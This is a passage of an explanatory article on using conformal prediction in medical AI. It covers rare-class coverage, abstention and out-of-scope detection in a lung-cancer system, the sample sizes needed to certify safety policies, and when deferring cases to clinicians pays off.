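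Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers used several formulas, none of them correct for the setting where it was applied. The formula above is exact when the system learns the true label after every case and updates itself. If the clinic calibrates only once, its actual error rate may be above or below the one it chose, so the formula needs a margin for the difference.

A method can also produce more singletons without making them more reliable. The guarantee in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, for example, still holds only on average over all sets.

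The problem is worse when one class is rare. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested two-label tasks such as fraud detection and medical screening on 15 datasets. With a single threshold, coverage of the rare class fell below 1% in the worst case, where almost every fraudulent payment got either the single label "legitimate" or an empty set. A system that accepts single-label sets would have let the payments labelled "legitimate" through. Separate thresholds for the two classes raised coverage of the rare class by 62 percentage points on average.

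When a set is not a singleton, the reason matters to the person who takes over the case. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call a set with both labels an ambiguity rejection, because the model can't separate the two, and an empty set a novelty rejection, because the case fits neither. The second name can mislead, because with LAC and two labels, a set is empty when the higher probability is below the cut-off, which means that the two probabilities are close to even and the case is again ambiguous. A strange image gets a singleton if the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.99, so detecting cases that the classifier was never meant to judge takes a separate test.

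### Refusing a case

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test to conformal prediction in a system called TRUECAM. The system classifies slides of lung tissue as one of two kinds of cancer, adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. One component scores how much a new slide differs from the training slides, and a second discards parts of the slide that show no clear sign of either cancer. Conformal prediction then produces a set of labels. Because there are only two labels, a set containing both amounts to an abstention, and the slide goes to a pathologist.

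With one classifier and 95% target coverage, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients, and the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 14 to fewer than 4. Some of that drop came from TRUECAM's other components, which made the classifier more accurate. The final benefit also depends on the pathologists, because if they got 10 of the 15 abstentions wrong, as many patients would be misdiagnosed as before. At an error rate of 0.01, 1.9% of the single answers were wrong, compared with about one in eight when the system had to answer every time.

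The separate test mattered most when slides from outside the system's scope, such as lung tissue without cancer, made up half of the total. Without the test, coverage was 47.7% against a target of 95%, about what one would expect if neither label was ever right for the unsuitable slides. A version of the test that caught 98% of them raised coverage to 93.1%, but also rejected 13% of the slides that the system could have judged. TRUECAM also makes its sets longer to allow for unsuitable slides that the test is expected to miss, which brought coverage close to the target whatever the share of unsuitable slides.

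An abstention means that the slide probably shows one of the two cancers, while a refusal means that it may show neither. A clinic's screen should make this difference clear. For example, a dermatologist who reads "melanoma or mole" will not be looking for an insect bite. The study didn't have pathologists use the system, so it doesn't show how they would respond to either message.

### Refusing a claim about safety

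A clinic may also have to refuse to make a promise about its system. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* deals with systems that turn a set of diagnoses into an action, such as routine follow-up, biopsy or urgent referral. It counts a severe error when a patient with a dangerous condition gets an action that the doctors advising the project had marked as harmful, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. The severe error rate is calculated only over patients with dangerous conditions, so thousands of harmless moles don't lower it.

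The method builds many candidate policies on one part of the data and tests them on other parts. It certifies a policy if coverage is high enough and severe errors are rare enough, after allowing for chance and the number of policies tested. If no policy passes, it reports the results of the best one without a guarantee. It also gives no guarantee for a subgroup with too little evidence.

Most of the difficulty lies in the number of severe cases. Even if a policy makes no severe error in the test, showing that its true rate is at most δ takes

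n = ln η / ln(1 − δ)

severe cases, rounded up, where η is the accepted risk of a false certificate for one test. For a single test with δ at 1% and η at 5%, n is 299. If melanomas make up 10% of its patients, the clinic would need about 3,000 photographs with confirmed diagnoses. Testing many policies and subgroups at once requires a smaller η and more cases. The next table shows the numbers for the three collections of images in the study.

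| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Retina | 65 | 918 | 180 |

The method could not certify any policy at 1%. Testing fewer policies would have helped, but not enough, because even a single candidate would have needed 459 severe cases among the chest X-rays. At 5%, the method certified policies for the chest X-rays and the skin images. It also certified the claim for melanoma, but not the one for squamous cell carcinoma, a rarer skin cancer. The test data included only 42 squamous cell carcinomas, so even with no errors among them, the true error rate could have been as high as 21.6%.

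The method's penalty for harmful actions cut severe errors on the chest X-rays from 4.7% to 0.5%, averaged over ten random splits of the calibration data. It also tripled the average loss, because it led to more unnecessary tests and treatment. The case for the method is weaker on the skin images, where the average set held 6.2 of the eight possible diagnoses, too many to help someone reading the image. Taking the same safe action for every patient produced no severe errors and a lower average loss (1.25 against the method's 1.53). A clinic should compare an elaborate policy with a simple rule like this before adopting it.

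### What favours each output

**Number of labels.** With two labels, a set adds nothing to deferral, and the clinic only has to decide which singletons to accept. With more labels, it can apply the break-even rule at each list length. Suppose lists of two include the correct label 94% of the time, and the dermatologist picks it 85% of the time when it is there. She then gets 80% of those photographs right with the list, so the list is worth showing if she gets 72% of similar photographs right alone. If she gets 60% right with lists of six and 65% alone, the clinic should withhold those lists and defer. It would then have to recalibrate on the photographs that still get a list.

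**Human skill on hard cases.** If an expert's accuracy is higher than the lists' coverage, requiring the expert to choose from them can't improve it. A less accurate reader can gain a lot, but the classifier's top answer may be more accurate still. In the example with 100 patients, the dermatologist gets 28 hard photographs right alone and 30.4 with lists. If the classifier's top answer were right for 32 of them, a clinic interested only in accuracy would use that answer. These comparisons require knowing her accuracy on the hard photographs, which her overall record may not show.

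**Cost of human time.** Suppose instead that the classifier is right on only 20 of the 40 hard photographs. Deferral adds 8 correct diagnoses for 40 readings, so it is worthwhile if a reading costs less than a fifth of what a mistake costs. Giving her lists raises the gain to 10.4 correct diagnoses and the limit to about a quarter. Singh and colleagues derive a similar break-even cost by dividing the saving from fewer mistakes by the share of cases deferred. Their basic formula assumes a perfect reviewer, which would put the limit here at a half and greatly overstate the value of human review. They also give a version of the costs that includes human mistakes.

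The penalty assigned to a referral can greatly change how many patients a policy refers. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* added "refer to a human" to the possible actions for chest X-rays, on a scale where doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient has a penalty of 10. The policy referred every patient when the referral penalty was 0.3, 56% when it was 0.5, and 22% when it was 0.7. The paper treated referral as harmless, so a hospital with tired or overbooked radiologists would have to set the penalty higher.

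The human may have information that the model lacks. Suppose that examining the patient raises the dermatologist's unaided accuracy from 70% to 95% on some of the hard cases. A list with 95% coverage then can't improve her accuracy if she must choose from it. Deferral suits these cases, as does a list that she may overrule. She could also write down her own diagnoses first and let the model edit them, as in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*. This approach doesn't require deciding whether the human or the model should handle a case.

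Letting the classifier settle the 60 easy photographs leaves 1.2 mistakes. A dermatologist who caught them all would have to read 50 photographs for each mistake she prevented. That is not worth her time if the mistakes are keratoses labelled as moles, but it probably is if they are missed melanomas. The clinic could compromise by accepting single answers only for diagnoses where a mistake does little harm. Before accepting "mole" as a single answer, it would have to check how many melanomas get that answer. If it has too few confirmed melanomas to tell, photographs with the single answer "mole" should still go to the dermatologist.
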